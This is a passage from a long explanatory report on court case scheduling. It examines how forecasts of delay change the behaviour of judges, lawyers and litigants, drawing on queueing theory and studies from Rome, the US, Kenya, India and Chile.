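ThePrint has since reported that the court was redirecting judge time outside admission days towards long-pending cases, and that the effect on time to disposal was not yet known. This is some evidence of the court's priorities, but it does not test the simulation. An earlier version of the research, covered by the Indian legal news site Bar and Bench, found that adding a few judges or capping postponements could help considerably, but perhaps only temporarily unless the court also managed its workload better.

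### What happened when judges in Rome changed the order

Judges can also lengthen the queue by working on too many cases at once. Suppose two cases need two hearings each. A judge who finishes one before starting the other completes them after two and four hearings, an average of three. If the judge alternates between them, the first case takes until the third hearing and the second still finishes at the fourth, so the average rises to 3.5.

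*Don't Spread Yourself Too Thin* (2010), by Decio Coviello, Andrea Ichino and Nicola Persico, tested this idea on Italian judges who receive their cases by lottery. Judges who worked on more cases at once because of the lottery took longer to complete similar portfolios. *Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary* (2016), by Bray, Coviello and colleagues, reports that the same three economists later studied the Labour Court of Milan and estimated that a 1% increase in this juggling made cases last 2% longer.

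Bray and colleagues then tested a change in scheduling at Rome's labour appeals court. Judges there had booked one hearing at a time, so each new hearing went to the end of the calendar. A judge usually returned to a case about nine months and more than 500 other cases later, and had to spend much of the hearing rereading notes.

From January 2011, six judges instead estimated how many hearings each new case would need and booked them all at the start, at least six weeks apart. They usually booked two to four, preferring to book too few rather than risk empty slots. A case that needed another hearing went to the end of the calendar, as before.

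The court's records gave two reasons to expect this to help. First, a first hearing finished the case 29% of the time, a second 37%, a third 45% and a fourth 50%, so cases already under way were closer to completion. If the chance had fallen with each hearing, as it might when only the difficult cases remain, the old order could have been better. Second, in six of eight case types, a longer gap between hearings made the next hearing less likely to finish the case. To separate this effect from the judges' choice of which cases to hurry, Bray and colleagues used differences in gaps that came from how full each judge's docket was.

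They compared the six judges with 44 colleagues who kept the old system, using 185,000 hearings between 2005 and 2014. The whole court slowed down over this period, but the six judges slowed less. The average wait for one of their hearings was 48 days shorter than their colleagues' trend implied. At 2.3 hearings per case, this shortened cases by 111 days, or 12%.

Before the change, about 38% of hearings in each group finished a case. Afterwards the share was 39.5% for the six judges and 30.8% for the others. The estimated gain fell from 9.0 percentage points to 4.9 when Bray and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between judges and between months.

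The main weakness is that the judges were not assigned at random. The president of one section of the court approached the researchers and persuaded her five colleagues to take part. As a check, the researchers randomly relabelled judges as treated or untreated 10,000 times. Only 14 of these relabellings showed stronger effects on both completion and waiting than the real grouping. After the same adjustment for judges and months, 368 did. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the results, but the six judges, who shared a president, could still have differed from the rest in some other way.

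The appeal rate for the six judges' rulings also fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the others, or by 1.5 to 2.5 points under other versions of the analysis. The judges thought they decided better because they remembered more. The finding on appeals is less certain because it covers only cases that finished in the first 13 months.

The Rome study is evidence that a schedule can change how quickly cases finish. Judges, not software, made the forecasts, and the results do not separate the effect of booking by forecast from that of shorter gaps.

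### When waiting itself adds work

The Rome records suggest how a queue can sustain itself. Long gaps between hearings make judges forget the case, so each hearing is less likely to finish it. More cases then need another hearing, which makes the gaps longer.

Such a queue may have both a fast and a slow steady state. For example, the judge who receives nine cases a week might need four hours per case when the average time in the system is below five weeks, but 4.4 hours when it is longer, because the judge must reread the file and the parties must update their evidence. At four hours per case, the average time is one week, which keeps the work at four hours. At 4.4 hours, the average is 11 weeks, which keeps the work at 4.4 hours. If the court forecasts its own delay, one week and 11 weeks are both stable points.

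The court has an average of nine unfinished cases in the fast state and 99 in the slow one. If the judge is ill long enough to push the average delay past five weeks, the court may stay slow after the judge returns. A visiting judge who clears about 60 cases could return it to the fast state without a permanent increase in staff. But if the parties act on the published forecast instead of the actual delay, the court must also update the forecast, or they will keep preparing for an 11-week delay.

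In *Service Systems with Slowdowns*, Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov (2015) took a standard model, in which several servers share a queue and customers may give up waiting, and made service slow down as congestion rises. They found that the system can then have two levels of performance, one fast and one slow.

The order in which a system handles work can decide which state it reaches. *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* (2025) extends the analysis to several types of customer and finds that the choice that cuts waiting costs fastest today may trap the system in a state with long queues. For a court, this could mean taking many quick cases while a few complex ones grow stale and need more work.

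Hurrying can cause similar trouble. *When to use speedup* (2014) studies systems that serve people faster when busy, at the risk that some will have to come back. In some of these systems, hurrying never helps, and the queue shifts at random between two levels. A judge who cuts short the hearing about the damp flat saves half an hour that day, but may lose more time if the tenant wins an appeal and the court has to rehear the case.

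These are mathematical models of service systems in general. The Rome study supports one of their assumptions, that waiting can make a hearing less productive, but no published study appears to have found two steady states in a court's records.

### Putting the short cases first

A court that can forecast hearing length may want to hear short cases first. ThePrint published a proposal to measure Indian cases in minutes of judge time instead of hearings or years. It cites work by Rahul Hemrajani and Himanshu Agarwal, who used the Supreme Court's live case lists to measure how many minutes different types of case take to finish.

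If the forecasts are right and all the cases are ready, hearing the shortest first gives the lowest possible average wait. Suppose a judge has nine one-hour cases and one ten-hour case. With the short cases first, cases finish after an average of 6.4 hours of court time.

If the software forecasts half an hour for the ten-hour case, that case goes first, the nine short cases wait behind it, and the average rises to 14.5 hours. The opposite mistake adds much less delay. If the software forecasts 11 hours for one of the short cases, that case goes last and the average rises only to 7.3 hours. Two forecasting systems with the same average error can therefore cause very different delays, depending on whether their errors make long cases look short.

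In practice the judge would not hear all ten cases in one sitting. If the judge lets the long case run, the court must find new dates for the others, whose lawyers and witnesses may have to prepare again. If the judge adjourns the long case after half an hour, it returns to the queue. If the judge instead decides it on what has emerged in that half hour, the other cases can go ahead as scheduled, and the decision makes the forecast come true.

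A forecast of a long hearing can also help cause one. If a busy court always hears short cases first, new short cases keep going ahead of the long one. During the wait, witnesses forget details and expert reports go out of date, so the case may need more time when the judge reaches it. A court can limit this by moving cases up the list as they age, though the average wait gets somewhat longer.

The effect of ordering on the average is simple arithmetic, but no one has measured how often misjudged cases disrupt real lists or whether long forecasts lengthen hearings in this way. The results from the Rome judges don't measure either, because those judges ordered their work by which cases were already under way, not by forecast length.

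### When turning cases away makes the queue longer

An overloaded court might try to limit the cases it takes in. A criminal court cannot refuse a prosecution because it is busy, but a tribunal can tighten its entry criteria or use software to screen out claims it expects to fail. Queueing theorists call this admission control, and it shortens the queue if nobody else reacts.

Jacobovic and Stiebel (2026) proved in *When does admission control reduce congestion?* that admission control can increase congestion when people look at the queue to decide whether to join. Their first example can be adapted to a court that starts with two days of work. A few litigants have one-day cases and will file even if two days of work are waiting. Most have ten-day cases and will file only if at most one day of work is waiting.

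If the court stays open, one of the patient litigants may file on the first day. This keeps the workload above one day until the end of the second day, so the people with ten-day cases don't file, and at most two days of work remain. If the court refuses all filings on the first day, the workload falls to one day. When it reopens, someone with a ten-day case will probably file almost immediately, leaving ten days of work at the end of the second day.

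Their second example does not need very large cases. The impatient litigants bring cases of 0.9 days each. One patient litigant would have kept out two of them, but after the closure both get in. The court ends up with about 1.8 days of work instead of about one.

Both examples require a link between how long people will wait and how much work they bring. Jacobovic and Stiebel proved that if the two are independent, turning people away cannot, in a statistical sense, increase the workload before the queue next empties. Their work is purely theoretical, but the link is plausible in a civil court, where a company with a complex dispute may choose private arbitration while the queue is long and return when it shortens. To rule out the effect, a court would need to know whether people deterred by delay have longer cases than those who file anyway, but its records contain only filed cases.

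## How do parties and lawyers act on the dates they expect?

The legal scholar George Priest argued in 1989 that claimants in civil courts can undo a reform meant to shorten the wait for trial, because they consider the expected wait when deciding whether to settle. Most lawsuits settle, partly because a claimant who faces three more years of waiting may accept a smaller sum now. If the court adds judges and the wait falls, more claimants hold out for trial. Their trials lengthen the queue again, until the wait is long enough that more claimants settle. Economists call this balance a congestion equilibrium.

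The more strongly people respond to a shorter wait, the less of the improvement survives. Suppose a court holds 100 trials a year, the wait is three years, and new judges raise the number of trials to 120. If each year cut from the wait brings 20 more cases a year to trial, the wait settles at two years. If each year cut brings 100 more, it settles at 2.8 years, about ten weeks shorter than before. A planner who assumes that nobody will respond expects the queue to disappear. Under Priest's theory, a forecast of a short wait is self-defeating because people who believe it bring more cases to trial, which lengthens the wait.

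George and Guthrie (2004), in *Induced Litigation*, extended the argument by comparing courts with roads. Transport researchers generally find that 1% more road capacity brings 0.5% to 1% more driving in the long run, so new traffic takes up at least half of the new space. George and Guthrie argue that faster courts would likewise attract disputes that people now take to mediation or to other courts. A court could even end up more congested than before it expanded. Their argument rests on the analogy, and they concede that the traffic evidence is unclear, because governments tend to build roads where traffic would have grown anyway.

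In *The duration of personal injury litigation*, Spurr (2000) tested Priest's theory on 7,270 medical malpractice claims from Michigan and 113,965 injury and death claims from Manhattan and the Bronx. A programme to reduce delay shortened the time to settlement and to verdict. The central response in Priest's model is that a larger share of cases goes to trial, and Spurr found no evidence of this. Spurr did find strong evidence that people filed more cases, but over the years studied the extra filings did not cancel out the time saved.

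*Backlogs and litigation rates* (2017) compared 36 European countries between 2006 and 2012. Larger backlogs reduced litigation only in countries where people already sued a lot and judges were highly independent. This is a coarse test because a national count of pending cases per judge is a poor guide to the wait that any one claimant expects. The results fit a weaker version of the theory, in which people respond to delay, but not enough to return it to its earlier level.

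### Busy courts that were fast

If workload determined delay, courts with similar workloads should take about as long as each other. Church, Carlson and colleagues (1978), in *Justice Delayed*, found that they did not. They sampled about 500 civil and 500 criminal cases that finished in 1976 in each of 21 American city courts, and interviewed judges and lawyers in eight of the cities. The figures that Church and colleagues give for tort cases, which are mostly injury claims, include these four courts:

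| Court | New tort cases per civil judge | Median days from filing to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Lauderdale | 240 | 298 |
| Miami | 519 | 331 |
| San Diego | 179 | 574 |
| Houston | 543 | 594 |

Slow courts had bigger backlogs, but Church and colleagues thought the slowness might have caused the backlogs. They gave the example of two car factories that finish the same number of cars each day. If one takes two days to build a car and the other takes one, the slower factory has twice as many unfinished cars on the floor. Dallas and Detroit looked much like this. Their courts finished almost the same number of tort cases per judge each year, 338 in Dallas and 354 in Detroit, but the median case took 322 days in Dallas and 788 in Detroit.

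Church and colleagues attributed such differences mainly to "local legal culture", the shared expectations, habits and informal rules of a city's judges and lawyers. Lawyers in Miami said they were used to speed, while most in Detroit, where the median jury trial began almost three and a half years after filing, did not see delay as a problem. One Detroit lawyer, whose cases were not ready, said, "If they cut the docket down I'd be in trouble." A lawyer who expects a three-year wait can take on more cases and prepare each one later, and then needs the three years. This makes the forecast self-fulfilling, the opposite of what happens in Priest's theory.

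The best numerical evidence for local culture comes from comparing state and federal courts in the same cities. The two have different procedures and caseloads, but if lawyers' habits matter, a city with a slow state court should tend to have a slow federal one. The correlation between the two courts' median times was 0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Much of it comes from Boston, the slowest city on both measures, and leaving Boston out of the 17 cities with both figures lowers the correlation to about 0.38. Miami and Fort Lauderdale also have the same federal figure because they share a district, so they are not really separate pieces of evidence.

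Most of the remaining evidence comes from interviews with lawyers whom the researchers found through local contacts. Church (1981), in *Who Sets the Pace of Litigation in Urban Trial Courts?*, later tried to measure the attitudes directly. The article concludes that the legal community as a whole sets the pace, and that its consensus makes it hard to move cases faster than "normal".

Marvell, Luskin and Moody (1988), in *Court Congestion and Trial Rates*, called comparisons of many courts at a single time "inherently inadequate" for establishing causes, and included the 21-court study among their examples. They were studying whether congestion affects how many cases go to trial, but the objection applies to culture too. Detroit's lawyers may have expected delay simply because they had lived with it for twenty years. If delay and expectations reinforce each other, comparing 21 courts at one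 time cannot show how much each contributes.

Three Detroit lawyers said that if the court became much faster, they would have to change when they filed. Church and colleagues took this to mean that lawyers would file later, and pointed out that clients might then wait as long as before. The court measures delay from filing, so its recorded delay would still fall. Software fitted to those records would forecast shorter cases, and the forecasts would be accurate for the period the court records. Legal deadlines for suing and clients' impatience somewhat limit how late lawyers can file.

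### Deadlines that people believe

An official time limit affects behaviour only if people expect someone to enforce it. In 1976, Louisiana law allowed 730 days between arrest and trial for most serious crimes, yet the median case in New Orleans finished 67 days after arrest. New York's limit was 180 days, but the median case in the Bronx took 343 days.

The deadlines that mattered were informal. The New Orleans prosecutor wanted trials within 60 days of arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge. The Bronx court forced a case to trial only after the defendant had spent a year in jail or more than 18 months on release. In both places, the typical case ended around or somewhat before the time when the pressure began. Perhaps people worked towards the deadline, or officials chose deadlines they could already meet.

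A believable trial date can also prevent the trial. Virtually every judge and lawyer whom Church and colleagues interviewed described cases that would settle only once a trial was close and unavoidable. If both sides believe a forecast that their trial will start on Monday, they may settle on Friday, making the forecast wrong. Sides that expect a postponement may not call their witnesses or read the papers, and then have to ask for a postponement. Church and colleagues also warned that over-listing weakens belief in trial dates and so delays settlements.

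It is hard to tell from court records how lawyers respond to the trial dates they expect. Of the five civil courts the researchers visited, Miami's was the only one where lawyers seemed to expect a trial to start on the first date set. But only 6% of its jury trials did, compared with 34% in Minneapolis. These figures cover only cases that ended in a jury verdict, so they leave out every case that settled because the date was believable. A court that checks its dates only against completed trials could therefore miss their main effect, which is to prompt settlements.

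In 1988, Marvell and colleagues wrote that the argument for firm trial dates had apparently never had credible empirical support. They still thought it deserved considerable respect because the people who made it often had first-hand experience running courts.

### Guilty pleas and missing witnesses

Leveson suggested that a distant trial date might lead a defendant to put off pleading guilty in the hope that a witness gives up, and a simple calculation shows why. English courts reduce the sentence for a guilty plea, with a larger reduction for an early one. Suppose a defendant on bail would get 24 months for pleading guilty now and 32 months for doing so on the morning of the trial. The prosecution depends on one witness, who has a 2% chance of giving up in any month.

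If the trial is six months away, there is an 11% chance that the witness will have given up by then. Waiting leads to an average sentence of about 28 months, so an early plea is better. If the trial is three years away, the chance rises to 52% and the average sentence falls to about 15 months. Waiting becomes the better choice when the trial is more than about 14 months away. Cutting the wait from 15 months to 13 would therefore change this defendant's choice, but cutting it from three years to two would not.

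When a defendant gambles on delay, either the prosecution collapses or the defendant pleads guilty late (a "cracked trial"), and the court doesn't need the days it set aside. Forecasting software would correctly learn that trials with distant dates seldom use all their allotted days. If the court then gave the nearer dates to cases that looked more likely to need a trial, the other cases would wait longer, and their defendants would have more reason to gamble.

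Marvell and colleagues describe an economic argument that long delays make jailed defendants more willing to plead guilty, because a plea ends the wait. They add that defendants on release may prefer delay. A forecast of a long wait could therefore lead jailed defendants to plead sooner and released defendants to plead later, with little change in the average time to a plea.

Earlier research on congestion and trial rates was similarly inconclusive. Of the seventeen studies Marvell and colleagues counted, ten found little or no relationship, six found fewer trials where congestion was worse, and one found more. Weak results like these would appear if opposite reactions cancelled out, but also if nobody reacted. None of this research tests Leveson's claim about witnesses. Testing it would require records of when witnesses withdrew and how long they had been told to wait.

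### Lawyers who expect not to be heard

Indian practitioners describe a court where nobody trusts the hearing date. *Indian courts are operating like a lottery. They need smarter case scheduling* (2026), an opinion piece in ThePrint, gives early figures for the Original Side of the Bombay High Court, which hears new cases rather than appeals. In recent years, nearly 50% of the matters listed for a given day went unheard, and 30% of those heard were adjourned or otherwise lacked substance. Those figures imply that about 35% of listed matters made progress, though the article says 20%. The data come from a company that one of the writers co-founded.

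According to the article, lawyers routinely accept overlapping dates because they count on some of their cases not being reached. It also says that lawyers prepare with less urgency and that litigants have learned that courts tolerate absence. The article has no figures for overlapping dates or preparation, so those two claims rest on testimony.

Lawyers have an incentive to double-book when their cases may not be reached on the listed day. Suppose a lawyer has cases in two courtrooms on the same day, each with a 50% chance of being reached. With only one case, half of the lawyer's trips to court would be wasted. With both, there is a 75% chance of at least one hearing and a 25% chance of a clash, in which case the lawyer has to ask one judge for an adjournment. If every lawyer does this, a quarter of the cases that judges reach will be adjourned because of a clash. A listing officer who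 sees so many adjournments has good reason to list extra cases, which keeps the chance of being reached low.

The courts would find it difficult to escape this situation by improving their lists alone. Suppose they shorten the lists so that judges reach 90% of cases, but lawyers keep double-booking out of habit. The chance of a clash rises to 81%, and 45% of the cases that judges reach end in adjournment. The reform would look like a failure until lawyers learned to trust the new dates. Software refitted before then would forecast more adjournments, and if the courts responded by lengthening the lists again, lawyers would have been right to keep double-booking.

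### Callers who are told how long they will wait

None of these studies isolates the effect of publishing a forecast. Studies of call centres come closer, because many call centres tell callers how long they are likely to wait and can record who hangs up. *How Do Delay Announcements Shape Customer Behavior?* (Yu, Allon and Bassamboo, 2017) used data from a medium-sized call centre. Its first analysis, which made few assumptions about how callers decide, did not clearly show whether announcements changed behaviour.

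In a fitted model where callers weigh the cost of waiting against the value of getting through, announcements changed both what callers believed about the queue and how much each minute of waiting bothered them. Callers minded each minute less when the announcement went with a longer wait.

Some callers who hear that the wait is long will hang up, which shortens the queue and makes the announcement too pessimistic. Others become more patient and stay, which keeps the queue long. These opposing effects might explain why the first analysis was unclear.

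A claimant told from the start to expect a case to last 18 months might similarly mind the twelfth month less than one told to expect six. But callers can easily hang up and try again the next day, while a claimant can leave a court's queue only by settling or giving up the claim, and a defendant usually cannot leave at all. The call-centre result is therefore good evidence that published forecasts can change people's patience, but weaker evidence of how much they would do so in a court. Yu and colleagues also used the model to compare different kinds of announcement and found that very fine detail may be unnecessary. If this holds for courts, a range such as six to nine months might serve parties about as well as an exact date.

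### Choosing when to join the queue

People can also respond to a forecast by coming at a different time. *A survey of queueing systems with strategic timing of arrivals* (Haviv and Ravner, 2020) reviews models of a service that opens for a fixed period, such as a day, and lets people choose when to arrive. Everyone wants to avoid the crowd, but how crowded it is at any time depends on when the others choose to come. Researchers look for a Nash equilibrium in these models, which is a pattern of arrivals in which nobody could do better by changing only their own arrival time.

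Suppose 60 tenants with urgent applications can come to a housing court in either the morning or the afternoon. The average wait in minutes equals the number of people in the session. Last week 40 came in the morning and 20 in the afternoon, so the court forecasts waits of 40 and 20 minutes. If everyone believes the forecast, all 60 come in the afternoon and wait an average of an hour. A forecast can be right for both sessions only if it predicts 30 minutes for each and the tenants then split evenly.

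*Strategic timing of arrivals to a queueing system with scheduled customers* (2025) adds people with appointments to the queue, and the others choose their arrival times around them. In the housing court, if ten people have booked morning hearings, waits are equal when 25 of the tenants without appointments come in the morning and 35 in the afternoon. A forecast fitted before the court took those bookings would be wrong for both sessions. Even when waits are equal, people may be worse off than if someone had assigned their times. Haviv and Ravner review work on how large that loss can be.

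These models are theoretical, and most parties cannot choose the hour of their hearing, but they have more control over when they enter the queue. The Detroit lawyers who talked of changing when they filed were making the same kind of choice as the tenants, but on a scale of years rather than hours.

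## How far has changing the schedule changed what happens to cases?

In 1990 the US Congress passed the Civil Justice Reform Act, which required every federal trial court to write a plan for cutting cost and delay in civil cases. Several evaluations that followed, and a later experiment in Kenya, tested early trial dates, deadlines, procedural tracks and performance reports. These studies examine how scheduling affects outcomes, but none isolates the effect of a court acting on a forecast about an individual case.

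### Early trial dates

The Act required ten pilot districts to adopt certain methods of managing cases, such as involving a judge early. *Just, Speedy, and Inexpensive?* (Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues, 1996), an evaluation for the American research institute RAND, used more than 12,000 cases to compare the pilots with ten similar districts that had no such obligation. The pilot programme made little difference to how long cases took, how many hours lawyers worked or how fair lawyers thought the process was.

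This is probably because most judges carried on as before. Their time sheets showed no change in the average time they spent on civil cases, and the great majority said they managed cases no differently. The comparison districts also wrote plans under the loosely worded Act, which further reduced the difference between the two groups of districts.

Judges nevertheless managed cases very differently, so the researchers could compare the results, adjusting for features such as complexity. If a judge began managing a case within six months of filing, the median time to finish fell by about a month and a half. Setting a trial date in those six months cut it by another one and a half to two months. Districts could save a further month and a half by allowing four months instead of six for discovery, the stage in which each side obtains evidence from the other. Together, the three changes could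 save four to five months, or about 30% of the median for cases that lasted at least nine months.

Early management also made more work for lawyers. *Discovery Management* (Kakalik, Hensler and colleagues, 1998) looked again at cases filed in 1992 and 1993, concentrating on 1,624 that lasted more than nine months. It separated districts that required lawyers to agree a joint case plan from those that did not.

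| What the judge did in the first six months | Joint plan required | Median days to finish | Median lawyer hours per litigant | Share with no discovery hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed the case and set a trial date | Yes | 448 | 80 | 3% |
| Managed the case and set a trial date | No | 398 | 100 | 8% |
| Managed the case, no trial date | Yes | 465 | 75 | 13% |
| Managed the case, no trial date | No | 480 | 95 | 15% |
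| Did not manage the case | Either | 525 | 60 | 22% |

These figures are unadjusted. After adjustment for other differences, early management saved 104 days when combined with a joint plan and a trial date, about 85 days with a plan but no trial date, and about 29 days with neither. The 29-day saving could be due to chance once the analysis allows for similarities among cases in the same district. Early management added 26 to 31 hours of lawyers' work where there was no joint plan and almost none where there was one. The estimate for cases with a joint plan is imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals running from about 20 hours fewer to 28 hours more.

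The last column suggests how a schedule can create work. Interviews indicated that once a judge set a deadline for discovery, lawyers felt they had to begin it, even if the case was about to settle. A timetable that assumes four months of discovery may therefore lead lawyers to do discovery that a settlement would have made unnecessary. Part of the pattern could also be due to judges stepping in early in cases that obviously needed discovery.

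Nobody assigned these methods at random, and a judge who likes setting early trial dates may also be good at pressing people to settle. Kakalik and colleagues therefore treated their estimates as an upper bound on the effect of every judge using the methods. They also included only cases that lasted longer than nine months, which leaves out any that early management had already ended. Only 47% of the lawyers they surveyed replied, which matters more for the figures on hours than for those on time.

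Setting a date can delay a settlement as well as speed it up. The federal trial court for northern West Virginia sends selected civil cases to mediation during a "settlement week". In the Federal Judicial Center's *Report to the Judicial Conference Committee on Court Administration and Case Management* (1997), 46% of 74 lawyers thought this had shortened their case and 14% thought it had lengthened it. Even among lawyers whose cases settled because of the programme, 15% said it had made the case longer. The report suggests that some of these cases could have settled earlier, but the parties waited for the next settlement week before negotiating seriously. These are lawyers' impressions from a small court, but they are consistent with what lawyers elsewhere have said about settling only when a trial is close.

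### Sorting cases by expected complexity

Under differentiated case management, a court assigns each case to a track soon after filing, based on how much preparation and supervision it will probably need. Some courts have three tracks, for simple, standard and complex cases, and others have six or more. Each track has its own steps and deadlines. The assignment is a forecast, and the deadlines help make it accurate, because a case on a 90-day track has to be ready in 90 days.

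The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance paid for six pilot projects, which began in 1988. Its *Differentiated Case Management* (1993) reports large improvements. In Tacoma, 88% of drug cases finished within 90 days, up from 11% the year before, although the number of drug cases had risen by about half. Detroit received 35% more criminal cases over two years, but its backlog did not grow. In St. Paul, the number of pending civil cases fell from 12,008 to 680 in eight months.

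All of these figures come from the programme's sponsor and compare a court with its own past. Still, a change in the mix of cases could not easily explain Tacoma's. For every 100 drug cases before the programme there were about 150 afterwards, of which 132 finished within 90 days. Even if all 50 extra cases were easy enough to finish in that time, 82 of the other 100 must have done so too, compared with 11 of 100 before. The court was handling cases differently, but the attention that came with a federal project could have caused this as much as the tracks did. St. Paul's figure is harder to interpret, because a court that removes 94% of its pending cases in eight months may have been closing dormant files, which shortens the list without giving anyone an earlier hearing.

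The RAND evaluation could have provided a better test, but the courts hardly used their tracks. Six of the ten pilot districts planned to have them, but only one put a substantial number of cases through them. Judges and lawyers told Kakalik and colleagues that it was hard to choose the right track from the facts available at filing, and that judges preferred to tailor the process to each case and to their own way of working. Better forecasting software might help with choosing a track, but it would not change that preference.

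A court that assigns cases to tracks also needs to find out when it has put a case on the wrong one. The Bureau of Justice Assistance advises courts to monitor requests for extra time, since many requests would suggest that a track's deadlines are too short. But it also advises them to grant extensions rarely and only for exceptional cause. Lawyers who expect a refusal may drop a witness instead of asking, and the court would then see few requests and conclude that its deadlines were about right.

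### One-page reports in Kenya

The Kenyan judiciary has run the strongest of these tests. For *Making Information Actionable* (2026), Chemin, Chen and colleagues helped it send courts one-page reports on their own adjournments. J-PAL's *Data Science for Justice* describes the algorithm behind the reports. It measures each court's reasons for delay and predicts how much the court's performance would improve if it addressed them.

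The experiment covered all 123 court stations in the country. A station is a site that can contain a High Court, a lower magistrates' court or both. In a randomly chosen third of the stations, judges received reports. In another third, judges also shared the reports with a committee of lawyers, police, prosecutors and local representatives. The rest received no reports. A single report in February 2019 had no clear effect, but quarterly reports from August 2021 to August 2022 did.

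In the High Courts, the quarterly reports lowered the chance that an appearance ended in an adjournment by 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 8). For full hearings, rather than brief procedural appearances, the estimated reduction was 7 points, compared with an earlier adjournment rate of 18% in the control courts. Magistrates' courts showed no effect. Sharing the reports with the committees made no difference either, so Chemin and colleagues think judges were responding to scrutiny from their superiors.

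Most of the reduction, 3.5 of the 4.3 points, was in adjournments caused by the court, often because the judge was absent. Adjournments caused by lawyers or absent parties fell much less. The resource channel therefore seems to have contributed more to the reduction than the party channel.

Chemin and colleagues write that the reports "essentially" eradicated adjournments in the High Courts, but their figures make this doubtful. At the start, adjournments caused by the court ended only 1.4% of appearances in the control courts. A drop of 3.5 percentage points from that level is impossible. Unless the courts that received reports began with a much higher rate, part of the effect must have come from adjournments rising in the control courts. That part would still be useful, but it would mean the reports prevented an increase in adjournments rather than reduced them.

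Cases filed in the last five months of 2021 finished 107 days sooner, or about 10%, in courts with reports, with a confidence interval of roughly 30 to 183 days. Fewer adjournments would directly explain only around 25 of those days, because an adjournment adds about three months and its probability fell by 7 percentage points at each of four hearings. Perhaps one adjournment leads to others, or judges worked harder because they knew they were under scrutiny. The data also end in March 2023, when many of these cases were unfinished, although Chemin and colleagues got similar results with methods that allow for this.

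Estimates have changed between drafts, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, *Data Science for Justice*, Chemin, Chen and colleagues (2022) reported that combining information with accountability cut the length of cases by 22%.

The Kenyan reports did contain a forecast, though for a court rather than a case. In older data, an adjournment rate one percentage point lower went with a clearance rate about 5 points higher in civil cases and 1 point higher in criminal ones. The reports used this correlation to predict how much judges would gain by fixing their three main problems. If judges acted on the forecasts, adjournments should have fallen more in civil cases. The estimated falls were 8 points for civil hearings and 2.9 for criminal ones, but both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be chance. Every court that received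 the forecast also received the rest of the report and a letter in which the Chief Justice told it to act on the recommendations, so the experiment cannot isolate the forecast's effect.

It is also unclear whether the improvement would last, because faster courts attracted more cases. Before the reports, a typical control court received 2.0 cases a day and finished 2.2. The reports increased new cases by an estimated 1.0 a day and finished cases by 0.5. Chemin and colleagues conclude that the courts kept up. But if the estimates are taken at face value, a court that had been slightly ahead would fall behind by about 0.3 cases a day, or 75 over 250 working days. The confidence intervals are wide enough to include no growth in the backlog. Still, Priest's theory predicts that faster courts will attract more cases, and two years of data may be too short to show how far the increase would go.

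A second randomised trial suggests that the form of a report matters. *Information Frictions and Court Performance* (Carrillo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Chilean family courts, whose managers had plenty of data but seldom used it well. It tested email reminders, a simplified dashboard and a dashboard that compared courts with their peers. The simplified dashboard raised clearance rates by about one standard deviation, and the other two had smaller effects.

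### Naming judges with overdue motions

The 1990 Act also created what American lawyers call the six-month list. On 31 March and 30 September each year, the federal courts list judges who have motions pending for more than six months or cases more than three years old. The judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, so in theory they could ignore it, but one told researchers that no judge likes being on this "report of shame", according to a review in Jotwell.

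Law Street Media's *The Two Days of the Year* shows that the list affects when judges rule. Rulings on motions for summary judgment, which are requests to decide a case without a trial, jump on the list's two deadlines each year. This does not establish that judges decide faster overall, because they might be putting off decisions until the deadline.

To find out, Miguel de Figueiredo, Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman used a rule that gives judges 30 days before a motion starts to count towards the six months. A motion filed on 29 August 2011 would appear on the following March's list if still undecided, while one filed on 31 August would not appear until September 2012. A judge had about seven months to decide the first motion and about thirteen to decide the second, although the motions were probably much alike. The researchers compared almost 800 summary judgment motions filed that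 August and September, and also examined every federal civil case from 1980 to 2017.

*The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* estimates that the list shortens the average motion by 10 to 30 days, but lengthens some of those for which the deadline is least pressing. An earlier draft, reviewed in Jotwell, reported that about a fifth of the August motions that missed the March deadline then waited until roughly three weeks before the September one. A judge who was going to appear on the list anyway had little reason to hurry until the next deadline approached.

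Petkun (2021) applied a similar comparison to nearly 500,000 summary judgment motions, close to all of those filed in federal civil cases from 2005 to 2014. Judges resolved the motions most exposed to the list almost a month (15%) sooner than those least exposed. Petkun (2026), in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, estimates the difference at about 14%, but the total time saved at only about 4%.

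The two figures can both be right because a judge who spends time on one motion has less for others. Suppose a judge would take 200 days to decide each of two motions. If one has a nearer deadline, the judge may decide it after 180 days and the other after 210. The gap between them is 30 days, but the average has fallen by only five. RAND's comparison of cases with and without early trial dates may overstate the effect for the same reason, since an early date for one case can take a courtroom day from another. Petkun found that some of the time saved on a motion is also lost later in the case.

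The evidence on cases more than three years old conflicts. Kakalik and colleagues noticed that the number of these cases had fallen since publication of the list began, even as the total number of pending cases rose, and thought the list was responsible. De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman had far more years of data and found that the three-year rule did not make cases close faster. Judges already finish most cases within three years, so few are near enough to the limit for it to matter. The later finding is more convincing because the earlier one relies on a trend without a comparison.

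The list is also imperfect. In a lawsuit over a confession that Denver detectives allegedly coerced, five motions for summary judgment were awaiting a decision, but the judge's official list included only two of them. The judge said the true number of overdue motions was higher than the list showed, the Denver Gazette reported. Judges can also give a reason for a delay, such as the complexity of the case, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s federal trial judges keep backlogs steady, but data show discrepancies* (2025).

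Even with perfect records, a forecasting model could mislead a court. It could accurately predict that motions filed in late August finish sooner than those filed in early September. But the difference comes from the reporting dates, which make judges hurry more with the August motions, and not from how hard the motions are. A court that used the forecasts to decide how much judge time each motion needed would give less to the August motions, even if they were just as hard.

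### Did faster decisions come out differently?

In the draft of the six-month study, judges were 18% more likely to rule for the defendant on motions they decided close to a list date. Appeals courts were also 40% more likely to send back cases that closed in list weeks. Both figures are relative increases, so if appeals courts normally sent back ten cases in a hundred, they would send back fourteen. De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman call their evidence of more errors suggestive. Judges may leave the hardest motions until the last moment, and hard motions are easier to get wrong at any time of year, so the list may not have caused the extra errors.

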